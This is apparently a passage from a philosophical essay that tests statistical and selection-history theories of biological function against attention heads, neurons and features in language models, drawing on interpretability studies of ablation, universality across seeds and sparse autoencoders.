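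The rate is how strongly the component performs the activity. For a name-copying head, it could be how much the head raises the score of the name it attends to. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 0.8 when the head raises that name's score by 3 points, but only 0.5 when the head raises the score by half a point. Then *v* is 0.8 and *v*′ is 0.5, and copying meets the first condition for a contribution. The second condition is much easier to check in a network than in a body, because researchers can often use path patching to remove one of a head's effects and keep another, which gives them something like the silent heart that Rubner could only imagine.

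The limit on inappropriate rates also affects how researchers should ablate a component. In the earlier example, the head outputs 4 + *s*, where *s* is +1 or −1 equally often, and the next unit subtracts 4. When *s* is +1, the correct output is 5, and the wrong output that the head has a real chance of giving is 3, since it gives 3 on half of all inputs. Comparing 5 with 3 is therefore a fair test of whether signalling *s* contributes anything, and resample ablation draws its values from these two outputs. Zero ablation and mean ablation instead compare the head's normal behaviour with outputs of 0 and 4, which Rubner's rule excludes because the head never gives them.

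Under this rule, supplying the constant is not a contribution. Every output of this head includes the 4, so there is no realistic rate at which the head supplies too little of it. The volume of the thump is not a contribution for the same reason. This result is reasonable, since the next unit just subtracts the 4.

But the rule would also exclude some constants that a network needs. Suppose a head lowers the score of a meaningless word by the same amount on every input, and without it the model would keep printing the word. Because the head never varies, it has no inappropriate rates, so by this rule lowering the score can't be its function. Hearts avoid this problem because they sometimes slow down or stop. One could widen the range of chances to include what the head might have done after a different training run. But in some runs the head might have ended up dead and output 0 on every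 input, which would make zero a realistic value after all. A researcher who uses Rubner's definition therefore has to specify where the chance comes from, and for a network with fixed weights the most obvious source is the variety of its inputs.

### Rival ways and lucky heads

Suppose 100 heads of one type lower a model's prediction error, 94 by copying a name and 6 by suppressing a word that has already appeared. A contributing head then has a 94% probability of contributing by copying and a 6% probability of contributing by suppressing. On Garson and Piccinini's definition, both are functions of this type of head if 6% is non-negligible. On Rubner's definition, only copying is a function, because nearly all of the heads contribute that way.

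Rubner's answer isn't obviously better. The six heads may suppress repeated words reliably, on thousands of inputs, and calling that an accident seems wrong. His definition does even worse if the split is 60 to 40. Neither way of helping is then typical, so none of the 100 heads would have a function relative to this goal, even though all of them are useful. Boorse handles variation within a species by joining the variants with "or", so that it is typical of human blood to be A or B or AB or O. In the same way, "copying or suppressing" is typical of all 100 heads. But "pumping or helping with a diagnosis" is typical of hearts too, so this remedy would bring back the accident that Rubner wanted to exclude. One could also treat the copiers and the suppressors as two types, but that depends on how researchers sort components.

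The lucky head is a harder case for Rubner than the heart at the doctor's. Suppose there are 1,000 name-copying heads, and one of them happens to improve the answers to a few sums. If the circumstance is all text, nearly all the heads are in the reference class and only one contributes to arithmetic, so its help is an accident. But the circumstance could also be arithmetic problems with no names in them, which is a legitimate class of inputs because its definition doesn't mention the head. The other 999 heads then have nothing to copy, so they contribute nothing and drop out of the reference class. Only the lucky head remains, so every member of the class contributes by improving sums, and Rubner's account makes this a function of name-copying heads. The diagnosis case avoids this result only because hearts keep pumping at the doctor's.

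Rubner accepts something similar for a bacterium whose new mutation produces the first enzyme of its kind, which lets it digest a sugar it couldn't use before. Digesting the sugar is trivially typical of the one enzyme that contributes, so it is a function straight away. Rubner thinks people's intuitions about such a case are unsettled, and that if the gene spreads and most of the later enzymes don't help digest the sugar, biologists can stop calling this a function. But later enzymes that contribute nothing would not be in his reference class, so it is hard to see how they could count against the function.

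Garson and Piccinini's first condition requires a non-negligible chance that a part of the type contributes at all. This might exclude the lucky nudge, which only one head in 1,000 provides, but it would also exclude the function of sperm, since far fewer than one in a million ever fertilise an egg. A better definition would require nearly all parts of the type to be *able* to contribute in a certain way. That would exclude the nudge, since the other 999 heads couldn't improve a sum under any conditions, but keep the function of sperm, most of which could presumably fertilise an egg if they reached one first. It would also make the account more vulnerable to an old objection about epidemics.

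### Malfunction and epidemics

Rubner assigns functions to types of part, which lets him say that an individual part has a function it can't perform. In his terms, a part is dysfunctional relative to φ-ing, a goal *G* and a circumstance *C* if and only if:

1. *G* is a goal of systems of that type,
2. the part is unable to contribute by φ-ing in *C*, although φ-ing is a typical way for parts of its type to contribute to *G* in *C*, and
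3. this inability is not due to a trade-off.

A part is unable to contribute if it wouldn't contribute even in the right circumstances. A fasting person's stomach digests nothing, but it isn't malfunctioning, because it would digest food if there were any. A paralysed stomach would fail to digest food even if it contained some.

The exception for trade-offs handles a harder pair of cases, which Piccinini credits to Kingma. A stomach full of food may stop digesting because of hard exercise or because of poison. It contributes equally little either way, and Piccinini writes that the account he had defended with Garson and Corey Maley gave no way to distinguish the healthy stomach from the poisoned one. He answers that organisms have limited resources, so performing one function can leave less for another. Exercise involves such a trade-off because it diverts blood from the stomach to the muscles,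 whereas poison stops the stomach without one.

Networks have limited resources too. In most language models, a head's attention across all available positions must add up to 1, so more attention to one position leaves less for the others. Suppose a head's functions are to copy names and to close quotation marks. On a text that requires both, it may copy the name weakly because most of its attention is on the quotation mark. That would be a trade-off, whereas equally weak copying caused by corrupted weights would be a malfunction.

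This view depends on what is typical, and Karen Neander objected in 1991 that a bad enough epidemic could change that. If a disease stopped most hearts from pumping properly, pumping would no longer be typical, so it would no longer be the heart's function. The sick would then have nothing wrong with them, which she called "nonsense".

Boorse had already considered diseases that nearly everyone has. Tooth decay still counts as a disease on his definition, provided that no particular spot on the teeth is typically decayed. Lung irritation from polluted air affects everybody's lungs more or less evenly, so he added a clause that also counts environmentally caused limits on functional ability as diseases. Schwartz (2007), in *Defining Dysfunction*, points out that this clause doesn't explain why the part still has its function after it stops contributing. He also reports that Boorse later discussed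 dropping the clause.

Kraemer (2013), in *Statistical Theories of Functions and the Problem of Epidemic Disease*, claims that a more detailed statistical theory can deal with both epidemics and universal diseases. On this theory, a trait keeps its function through generations that never have occasion to perform it, as long as performing it would have been typical had the occasion arisen. This seems right for a head that closes quotation marks and receives no quotations for a month. But this alone doesn't answer Neander, because in an epidemic the occasions keep arising and the parts fail.

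Rubner says only that Neander was criticizing Boorse's early version, and that he doubts the problem affects his own version but has no space to show it. His definitions do supply much of an answer. Suppose a fault ruins 990 of 1,000 name-copying heads and the other 10 still help by copying. Only 1% of the heads now contribute by copying, but the ruined heads contribute nothing, so the reference class excludes them and contains only the 10 that still copy. Copying is therefore still the function, and the 990 are malfunctioning, as Neander thinks we should say.

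This answer has limits. If the last 10 heads fail as well, the class is empty, and "nearly all of its members" no longer picks out any activity. Total failure is far-fetched for hearts but ordinary for software, where every copy of a model can have the same damage. An epidemic could also give hearts a new function. Rubner denies that hearts are for helping with diagnoses, on the grounds that nearly all of them are healthy. If heart disease became common enough, nearly all the hearts at doctors' appointments might be helping with a diagnosis, and his definition would then count that as one of their functions.

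Requiring that nearly all heads of the type be able to produce an effect would exclude the lucky head, but it also defeats this answer to Neander, because 990 heads can no longer copy after the fault. Ignoring parts that contribute nothing lets a function survive an epidemic but also makes lucky effects count as functions. Counting those parts excludes lucky effects, but then an epidemic can remove the function. Counting only the abilities of healthy parts would avoid this problem, but the account was supposed to explain what makes a part healthy.

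### Where low function becomes malfunction

Most damage is partial. Schwartz describes a 70-year-old man whose heart used to push out about 50% of the blood it held with each beat, which is below the average of 60% but still normal. The figure has now fallen to 20%, fluid is leaking into his lungs, and his doctors diagnose heart failure. His heart still pumps, so a theory of function has to explain why 50% is merely low but 20% is a malfunction. Schwartz calls this the line-drawing problem.

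Boorse counts function as abnormal when it falls more than a certain distance below the average of the reference class, and he treats the exact distance as a matter of convention. He doesn't think the choice matters much, since most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. Schwartz disagrees, because some diseases are common. Alzheimer's disease affects about 16% of people over 85, and serious hip problems affect more than 30% of dogs in some breeds, so a cutoff that picks out only the lowest few per cent would classify many of these cases as normal. Such a cutoff would also classify some healthy people as abnormal. If every 20-year-old man had a heart that pumped out between 50% and 70% of its blood, none of them would be ill, but the lowest 1 or 2% would still count as abnormal.

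Both mistakes are easy to reproduce in a network. Suppose 70 heads copy the right name 97% of the time, and a training fault has left another 30 doing so only 40% of the time. The average is about 80%, and a cutoff two standard deviations below it, a common statistical convention, is about 28%, so all 30 faulty heads count as normal. If instead all 100 heads copied the right name between 95% and 99% of the time, a rule that classed the lowest 2% as malfunctioning would wrongly include two heads that work well.

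Schwartz proposes to consider consequences as well as frequency. The more harm a low level of function does, the higher we should set the threshold for normal function. He defines harm as a significant loss of some activity that has long been standard for the species or for the part. He doesn't measure it by survival and reproduction alone, because a blind person in a supportive society may live just as long and have just as many children as a sighted person. He also doesn't count something as harm just because the individual dislikes it. By his definition, liver cells that lose a normal ability to break down toxins are malfunctioning even if the liver as a whole copes without them. The same reasoning would apply to a head that has stopped copying names, even if other heads make up for it and the model's predictions are no worse.

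Schwartz admits that his proposal gives no exact rule and leaves some arbitrariness. It also depends partly on history, whereas Boorse and Rubner had hoped to assign functions without looking at a part's past. Schwartz requires the activity to have been standard for a long time, and he suspects that natural selection will always have acted on it. A network has no ancestors, so the nearest equivalent would be what its heads did during training.

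Hausman (2014), in *Health and Functional Efficiency*, accepts Schwartz's observations but thinks they are compatible with Boorse's theory. He argues that the line between health and pathology matters less than comparisons of how efficiently parts function. Such comparisons are attractive for interpretability because a researcher can report that one head copies the right name 60% of the time and that similar heads do so 97% of the time, without deciding whether the weaker head is broken. She still has to decide which heads are similar, since 60% could be the worst result among heads in one layer but an ordinary result among all the heads in the model.

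## Typical among which components?

A head that copies the right name 60% of the time may be doing badly or quite well, depending on the heads we compare it with. Anatomists seldom have this problem, because a species has millions of hearts, no two exactly alike, and they can recognise a heart without first deciding what it does. Rubner's account relies on both facts. It needs a type, which is a rule for deciding which parts are the same sort of part, and a reference class of contributing parts to compare. For an attention head, researchers have to choose both, and their choices can determine the head's function.

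### Copies, inputs and checkpoints

A company that runs a popular model keeps many exact copies of it on its computers. Heads are easy to match across copies, since the sixth head in the ninth layer is in the same place in each one. The copies also give a sensible standard for malfunction. If a disk error corrupts that head in one copy and it stops copying names, nearly all its counterparts still copy them, so the damaged head still has the function of copying names but can't perform it.

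But comparing copies of the same network can't separate a head's functions from its accidental effects. Suppose a head that copies names also happens to improve the answers to a few sums. It does both in every copy of the network, because every copy has the same weights. The two effects are therefore equally typical, and both count as functions, however many copies we compare.

Another option is to run one model on many inputs and treat each occasion as a member of the class. Over a million texts, the head might copy a name on 97% of the occasions when it contributes at all, and improve a sum on the other 3%. Copying would then be typical and the help with sums an accident, as we wanted. But these percentages depend on the texts as much as on the head. If a school used the same model for arithmetic homework, the 3% might become 90%. Helping with sums would then be the function and copying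 the accident, even though the weights were the same.

Some parts also do different useful things on different occasions. Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, discusses MT, a visual area of the brain where the same neurons signal how something is moving and how far away it is. If 60% of their useful responses concerned motion and 40% concerned depth, neither contribution would be typical. To solve this, Barack separates the competence to perform a function from its performance. MT is competent to signal both motion and depth, and the scene determines which it signals. He takes the standards for competence from evolution, development, learning and control, not from how often a part performs each function.

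Rubner can reach a similar result by treating scenes with motion and scenes with depth as different circumstances. It seems right to treat a network's inputs this way too, because an input is a situation in which a head acts, not another head. But the reference class then contains only one head again.

Engineers often save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and these at least differ from one another. A head keeps its place from one checkpoint to the next while its weights gradually change, so it is easy to match across checkpoints. But the class then consists of one head at different stages of training, and the engineers decide how many checkpoints come from each stage. Pythia, a family of open language models, has checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Suppose a head contributes by copying names from step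 1,000 to step 20,000, and by suppressing repeated words after that. Twenty checkpoints then show it copying and 123 show it suppressing. Suppression accounts for 86% of these, which counts as "nearly all" by the generous standard Rubner applies to sperm. If the engineers had continued to double the step number each time, five checkpoints would show copying and three would show suppression, so neither would be typical. The head's function would therefore depend on which checkpoints the engineers chose to save.

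Some heads lose their roles during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits at all 154 Pythia checkpoints, covering 300 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. They studied four simple tasks, including the sentences about Mary and John. Some heads that performed a step early in training later performed it weakly or not at all, although the models' performance on the task didn't fall. For example, successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a sequence (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), eventually did this less, although the ability it supported didn't decline.

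### A class of one

Researchers can observe a head across many copies, inputs and checkpoints, but it is still the product of one training run. The biological equivalent is the bacterium with the first sugar-digesting enzyme, an example Rubner takes from Weber. On Rubner's account, the enzyme has its function straight away. He counts this as an advantage because selection-history accounts can't give the enzyme a function until selection has acted on it, and many philosophers find that delay implausible.

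In a network that engineers train only once, every component is like the first enzyme, the only member of its class. If a head helps by copying names and also by slightly changing a few sums, both contributions are typical of its class, so both are functions. Typicality therefore can't distinguish functions from accidents in such a network.

Rubner deliberately made the account attribute functions readily to new parts, because biologists can withdraw an attribution if the gene spreads and most of the later enzymes don't contribute in the same way. It isn't clear what it would mean for a head in a network to spread. Copying the model multiplies the head, but the copies all contribute in the same way, so they could never be grounds for withdrawing the attribution. Retraining the model from another seed might produce heads that contribute differently, but these inherit nothing from the old ones.

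A footnote in Rubner's article makes this choice more important. He considers a creature that forms by chance as a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person, and so has no history. To decide whether its parts have functions, he suggests asking whether the parts of any offspring it had would contribute in the same way. If a network's offspring are copies, the answer is always yes, even for the lucky nudge. If they are retrained networks, the answer is unknown until someone trains some. Only retraining could show that the nudge was a fluke, and retraining the largest models is very expensive.

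### Finding the same part in another network

Networks that differ only in their random seed are the closest thing to members of a species. They have the same architecture and training data but different weights, so researchers could in principle compare them to find out which contributions are typical. But they first have to decide which unit in one network corresponds to which unit in another.

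Rubner explicitly identifies parts by their structure rather than their function. Structure here includes the fine structure of tissues, how the part develops and where it sits in the pattern of connections. This works well for organs. People long thought that the thymus, an organ of the immune system, did nothing. In the early 1960s researchers removed it from newborn rats and rabbits, saw that this harmed their growth and development, and concluded that it produces lymphocytes, a kind of immune cell. They could recognise the thymus in each animal before they knew what it was for.

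Position doesn't identify hidden units, the neurons between a network's input and its output, in this way. Take a network with two hidden units and one input, *x*. Each unit multiplies *x* by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The network computes:

output = 2 × max(0, *x*) + 5 × max(0, −*x*)

Unit 1 responds to positive numbers and unit 2 to negative ones. We can swap the two units, moving each one's incoming and outgoing weights with it.

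| Network | Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 × 3 + 5 × 0 = 6 |
| Original | −3 | 0 | 3 | 2 × 0 + 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Swapped | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Swapped | −3 | 3 | 0 | 5 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 15 |

The outputs are identical, but unit 1 now responds to negative numbers. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule. A layer's output is a sum with one term for each unit, and the order of the terms doesn't change the sum. This is called permutation symmetry. It also applies to the attention heads within a layer, because they all add their outputs to the same residual stream.

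Because of the symmetry, matching units by their number doesn't work. Random starting weights don't favour any position in a layer, so if exactly one of a layer's 1,000 units came to respond to negative numbers in every training run, it would be unit 17 in only about one run in 1,000. No position would typically have this role, even though some unit had it in every run.

Real models show the same mixture of regularity and disorder. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous token across several seeds and sizes of Pythia. These heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied considerably between seeds and even more between models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports very similar large-scale structure in four seeds of a small model,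 though it examined only one seed closely.

Rubner could reply that the relevant position is a unit's place among its connections, not its number. This would work in the small network, where exactly one unit receives *x* with a weight of −1 and passes on the result with a weight of 5, both before and after the swap. But a unit that receives *x* with a weight of −2 and passes on the result with a weight of 2.5 has the same effect, so the individual weights don't identify the unit either. In a deep network, most of a unit's connections also lead to other units that the researcher has yet to match. And anyone who knows a unit's weights and what they connect to already knows most of what the unit does, whereas anatomists could describe a thymus in detail without knowing what it did.

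Researchers usually match components by their behaviour, for example by looking for neurons that activate on the same inputs. This could make the account circular. If belonging to a type means activating after commas, then members of that type typically activate after commas by definition. Malfunction also becomes impossible to describe, because a neuron that stops activating after commas no longer belongs to the type and so no longer has the function it was supposed to be failing to perform.

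One partial way out of the circle is to match components by what activates them and then test separately what they contribute. Neurons in five networks might all activate after commas without all helping to predict the next word in the same way. If experiments showed that they did all help in the same way, that would be a discovery about what such neurons typically contribute. A neuron that still activated after commas but had lost its usual effect could then count as malfunctioning. But a neuron that had stopped responding to commas would no longer belong to the type, so it couldn't count as a malfunctioning member of it.

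### How often neurons and heads recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens in five versions of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one network, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. They subtracted the correlation that random mixtures of a layer's neurons would reach, and called a neuron universal if the average excess was above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.16% in the small one. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold has no principled basis.

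The neurons that passed usually had a clear interpretation. One activated when the previous token contained a comma, and another in medical texts. How well a neuron matched also varied relatively little between networks, so a neuron with a close counterpart in one network tended to have close counterparts in the others. This is the pattern that "nearly all" requires. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five networks, found that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints, and that ablating them significantly increased the loss. This shows that they contribute something, but they might do so in different ways in different networks.

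Under Rubner's definition, the other 95 to 99% of neurons can still have functions. A neuron with no counterpart is the only member of its type, like the first mutant enzyme, so everything useful it does is trivially one of its functions. If a neuron has counterparts in all five networks, a useful effect is one of its functions only if nearly all of the contributing counterparts help in the same way. Neurons without counterparts therefore acquire functions more easily than neurons found in every network, which is hard to accept in an account that explains function by what is typical.

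The largest comparison of attention heads is in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* by Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026). They trained each of 26 combinations of model design and training method 50 times from different seeds, or five times for the 12-layer models. They compared heads by which earlier tokens each one attended to on a fixed set of prompts, and scored each head by its best match in the same layer of every other network. A score of 1 means the same pattern of attention. In one eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and longer prompts lowered the scores sharply.

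Unstable heads can matter to a model's predictions. Bali and colleagues ablated heads and found that unstable heads in later layers tended to matter more than those in earlier layers, although the correlations were small and noisy. So a researcher can't assume that the heads that matter most to a model's predictions have typical roles.

They also found that heads in the deeper models matched much better across seeds when the models were trained with AdamW, a version of gradient descent that steadily shrinks the weights, than with the closely related Adam. The models' accuracy at predicting text hardly changed. A role could therefore be typical among networks trained with AdamW but not among networks with the same architecture trained with Adam, even if they all predict text equally well. Anyone who says that a head's role is typical for its architecture also has to specify the training procedure.

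### Features and the spaces they share

Neurons and heads may recur poorly because they are the wrong parts to compare. Many researchers instead look for directions, called features, with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the seventh layer of the same GPT-2 model. The autoencoders differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary contained a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%.

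All 96 dictionaries describe the same GPT-2 weights, so these figures measure how consistently the tool finds features, not whether different networks develop them. A feature that appears in only one dictionary might be partly a product of the tool, and it is doubtful whether it should be given a function at all. The proportion of unstable features also depends on the kind of autoencoder, ranging from 0.3% to 12% across the versions Gerasimov and colleagues compared on this layer.

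Removing stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. They also repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few features were stable there, yet automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well, so being able to describe a feature is poor evidence that it will recur.

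The unstable features weren't simply noise, because together their directions covered much the same subspace in one dictionary as in another. Similarly, any point on a map can be described by how far it lies to the north and east, or to the north-east and north-west, though the two descriptions have no direction in common. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this ambiguity could produce the instability. They built artificial data from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Sparse autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

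It is hard to say what a subspace like this is for. In GPT-2, the unstable features covered a region whose effective dimension was about 60% of the whole space's, compared with about 80% for the stable features. A region that large could carry information about many things. Bali and colleagues found similar robustness in networks trained from different seeds, where the residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads that write to it. But their similarity measure ignores rotation, so it can't show that any particular direction has the same role in two networks.

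### Recurring algorithms

Very small networks provide the clearest case of a recurring method with varying parts. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to take two operations, such as two ways of rearranging five objects, and name the single operation with the same combined result. Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement by a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one rearrangement after the other. The basic ways to do this are called irreducible representations, and there are several. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks look up the matrices for the two inputs, multiply them and read off the answer. In the network they studied most closely, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores, and removing the rest didn't affect the loss.

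Networks with different seeds and designs all used this algorithm, but they varied in which representations they learned, how many they learned, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues describe this as evidence for weak universality, the view that networks follow common principles, and against strong universality, the view that they develop the same features and circuits. In Rubner's terms, multiplying matrices is a typical way for units in these networks to contribute, but it need not be typical for them to multiply the matrices of a particular representation.

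Tigges and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. The heads in a Pythia circuit changed during training, but the algorithm they carried out stayed the same. Models of very different sizes also tended to use similar algorithms and similar kinds of head. Heads that copy the right name appeared in most of the models after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. Larger models generally used more components for the same task. Because the models have different numbers of heads and layers, their heads can't be matched one to one.

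Grouping heads from different architectures can make some of them count as malfunctioning even when they all behave alike. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a word that has already appeared and that the model is about to repeat. In GPT-2 small, they lower the score of the correct name. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that they lower the score of the wrong name, which helps the model. If we put both models in one reference class, only the Pythia heads contribute to naming the indirect object, so on Rubner's definition the function of the type is to suppress the wrong name. The GPT-2 heads would then count as malfunctioning only because their network is organised differently. It makes more sense to treat the two architectures as different species.

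The evidence about what is typical is therefore strongest for algorithms. For single neurons, it supports claims about only a small minority. About half the features in the main GPT-2 experiment were reliable enough to compare, but this does not establish that they recur in retrained networks. Subspaces recur more reliably than the unstable features inside them, but nobody has shown that these subspaces have specific functions. Hu and colleagues likewise suggest that the stable part of an explanation may lie at a higher level than the components researchers started with.

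However, a typical algorithm doesn't determine which component should perform each step. A researcher can say that networks of a certain kind typically name the indirect object by copying it, and that a particular head does the copying in her network. If that head breaks and nothing replaces it, she can also say that the network lacks a step that such networks typically have. But she can't infer from this which of the network's 144 heads should do the copying. To find out, she would have to look at an undamaged copy of the network, or at what the broken head used to do.

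## Can a history of selection give a part its function?

A broken part's past effects are a reasonable guide to its function, but every part has had many effects. A heart that no longer pumps blood once made a thumping sound as well as pumping. The selection-history account counts only the past effects that help explain why parts of that kind still exist. Philosophers developed this account for organisms, which have parents and offspring, so it isn't obvious that gradient descent can give a network the right kind of history.

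### Wright's two lines

The account goes back to Larry Wright's article "Functions" (1973). As Godfrey-Smith reports his formula, the function of *X* is *Z* if:

1. *X* is there because it does *Z*, and
2. *Z* is a result of *X*'s being there.

*Function and Teleology*, a survey chapter, uses windscreen wipers to illustrate the first line. Manufacturers put wipers on cars because wipers can clear water off the glass. The second line is also true, since the water is cleared because the wipers are there. Squeaking also results from the wipers' being there, but it isn't why cars have them. The formula also excludes uses that are merely convenient. In *Further Notes on Functions*, Grim (1977) remarks that his stuffed moose head is functioning as a hat rack, but holding hats isn't its function because he keeps it in his study as a decoration.

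Godfrey-Smith thinks Wright could define function in two lines because he required less of an explanation than earlier philosophers did. Carl Hempel and others held that explaining something means showing that it had to happen, or very probably would, given certain laws. Nobody can deduce that hearts exist from the fact that they pump blood, so on Hempel's view the pumping can't explain why they exist. For Wright, an explanation only had to identify a factor that makes some of the alternatives less likely. He also didn't need to define functions as contributions to a goal, because a lucky contribution doesn't explain why a part is there.

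In *Wright on functions* (1976), Boorse attacked the formula with counterexamples. In the best known, a hose carrying poisonous gas springs a leak. A scientist notices the hole, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The hole is still there because it lets out gas, and the gas escapes because the hole is there. This meets both conditions of the formula, so letting out gas should be the hole's function, which is absurd. Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's cases, in which a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger one. The small rock is there because it holds up the larger rock, since the stream would otherwise wash it away, but holding up the larger rock isn't its function.

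### Ancestors

In both examples, a single object stays where it is because of something it does itself. Hearts are different, because the pumping that explains why you have a heart took place in your ancestors. Ruth Millikan built this difference into her definition in 1984. As Godfrey-Smith summarises it, only members of a lineage of reproduced things can have functions, and a thing's function is whatever earlier members did that explains, through a process of selection, why the present ones exist. Neither the hole in the hose nor the small rock was reproduced from earlier ones, so neither has a function under this definition.

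Neander's definition of 1991 applies the same idea to physiology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes it in full. In outline, the function of an item *X* in an organism *O* is to do whatever:

1. items of *X*'s type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of *O*'s ancestors, and
2. caused natural selection to favour the genotype that gives rise to *X*.

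Looking to ancestors also explains how a trait's effect can be part of the reason the trait exists. The leading theory is that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies, but the flies that a zebra's stripes will deter tomorrow can't have caused those stripes. Garson answers that in the past, striped zebras left more descendants than plain ones because their stripes kept flies off, which is part of why there are striped zebras now.

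The account draws the function–accident distinction in the same way. A heart's sound may save a patient, but that isn't why hearts spread, so the sound is an accident and not the heart's function. The account also allows for malfunction, because a part's function depends on the past, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, both of which also depend on the past. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man whose damaged pineal gland can't secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still the gland's function, because the damage doesn't change what earlier pineal glands did.

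On this account, a part's function doesn't depend on how many parts of its kind currently work. If every heart stopped pumping tomorrow, pumping would still be their function, whereas Rubner's reference class would be empty. Rare traits can also have functions. Among ruffs, a species of wading bird, about 1% of males look like females. Garson says that these males' unusual features have functions, because selection can maintain a trait at a very low frequency.

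The drawback is that nothing has a function without a suitable past, so an organ that formed purely by accident would have none. Because a part's use can change over time, Godfrey-Smith and others count only recent selection.

New items are less of a problem if something that already has a function produces them. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), gives such items a derived function, which comes from the device that made them. For example, a chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. The pattern still has the function of matching the background, because the colour-changing mechanism has the function of making patterns that match. In abnormal conditions, the mechanism may produce a pattern that doesn't match, and that pattern then has a function it can't perform.

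### Selection of and selection for

Natural selection spread hearts that pump, and since those hearts also thump, it spread thumping too. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober uses a child's toy to explain why only the pumping counts. The toy is a closed tube of balls with several shelves across it, and each shelf has smaller holes than the one above. If a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. All the smallest balls happen to be green, and none of the others are. The toy therefore sorts out the green balls, but they fall through because they are small. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* green balls, the things that got through, and selection *for* small size, the property that got them through.

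Repainting the balls would show the difference, since a small ball painted red would still reach the bottom and a large one painted green would still get stuck. Buller discusses a standard formulation of the selection-history account, on which a trait has the function of producing an effect only if there was selection for the trait, over alternatives, because it had produced that effect. An ancestor with Rubner's imagined silent heart would have done just as well as its rivals, so there was selection for pumping but only selection of thumping.

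The test doesn't always pick out a single function. Pumping moves the blood, moving the blood delivers oxygen, and the oxygen keeps the animal alive. All of these effects helped hearts to spread, each by way of the next. A selection-history theorist can accept them all as functions, but then "the function" of the heart is again one item picked from a list, though a much shorter list than Cummins allows.

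### Lasting without reproducing

Requiring reproduction excludes the leaking hose, but it also excludes some plausible functions. A young brain forms far more synapses, the junctions between neurons, than it keeps. Synapses don't reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do. Garson also mentions a baby who learns that a piercing cry gets its father's attention better than a softer one. The baby keeps using the piercing cry because it works, though the cries don't form a lineage.

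Godfrey-Smith noticed this drawback in 1993. The philosopher Fred Dretske had argued that when an animal learns, an internal state can come to control a movement because the state indicates something about the world. Indicating that thing is then the state's function. This account fits Wright's two conditions well, but not a definition that gives functions only to members of reproducing lineages.

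Garson therefore extended the account in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, first published in 2017. On his theory, the function of a trait is an activity that made a difference, within a population, to either of two things:

- how much the trait's bearers reproduced compared with others (differential reproduction)
- how long they lasted compared with others (differential retention)

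Anything that has a function on the older account has the same function on Garson's. His main argument for the extension is that differential retention, without any copying, has the two features that made the older account attractive. It explains why a part is there, and it allows the part to malfunction. If a synapse survived because it carried a certain signal, carrying that signal helps to explain why the synapse is there, and the synapse can later lose the ability to carry it.

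Brandon Conley replies that Millikan's derived functions already cover this case. The brain has an evolved mechanism for pruning synapses, and a synapse that it leaves in place can derive its function from the mechanism's. Garson grants that this combination is powerful, but he denies that a reproduction requirement rules out absurd cases. For example, Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that clones ball bearings. Through an accident of its design, smooth bearings are more likely to fall into the gaps where the machine copies them, so smooth bearings gradually take over. They multiplied because they were smooth, but it would be odd to say that their smoothness has a function.

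Garson's theory also allows one part to have conflicting functions. The brain's reward system evolved to make people pursue things like food and sex, but drug use may also give it the function of pursuing cocaine to the exclusion of both. Harriet Fagerberg counts this against the theory. Garson finds the result interesting and points out that the older account has conflicts too, because selection can favour a trait among individuals and oppose it among groups.

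### Do rocks have functions?

If a thing can get a function by outlasting others, rocks may have functions too. The sea wears away the soft rocks on a beach and leaves the hard ones. The hard rocks last because they are hard, but hardness isn't *for* resisting the sea, and a hard rock that erodes anyway hasn't malfunctioned.

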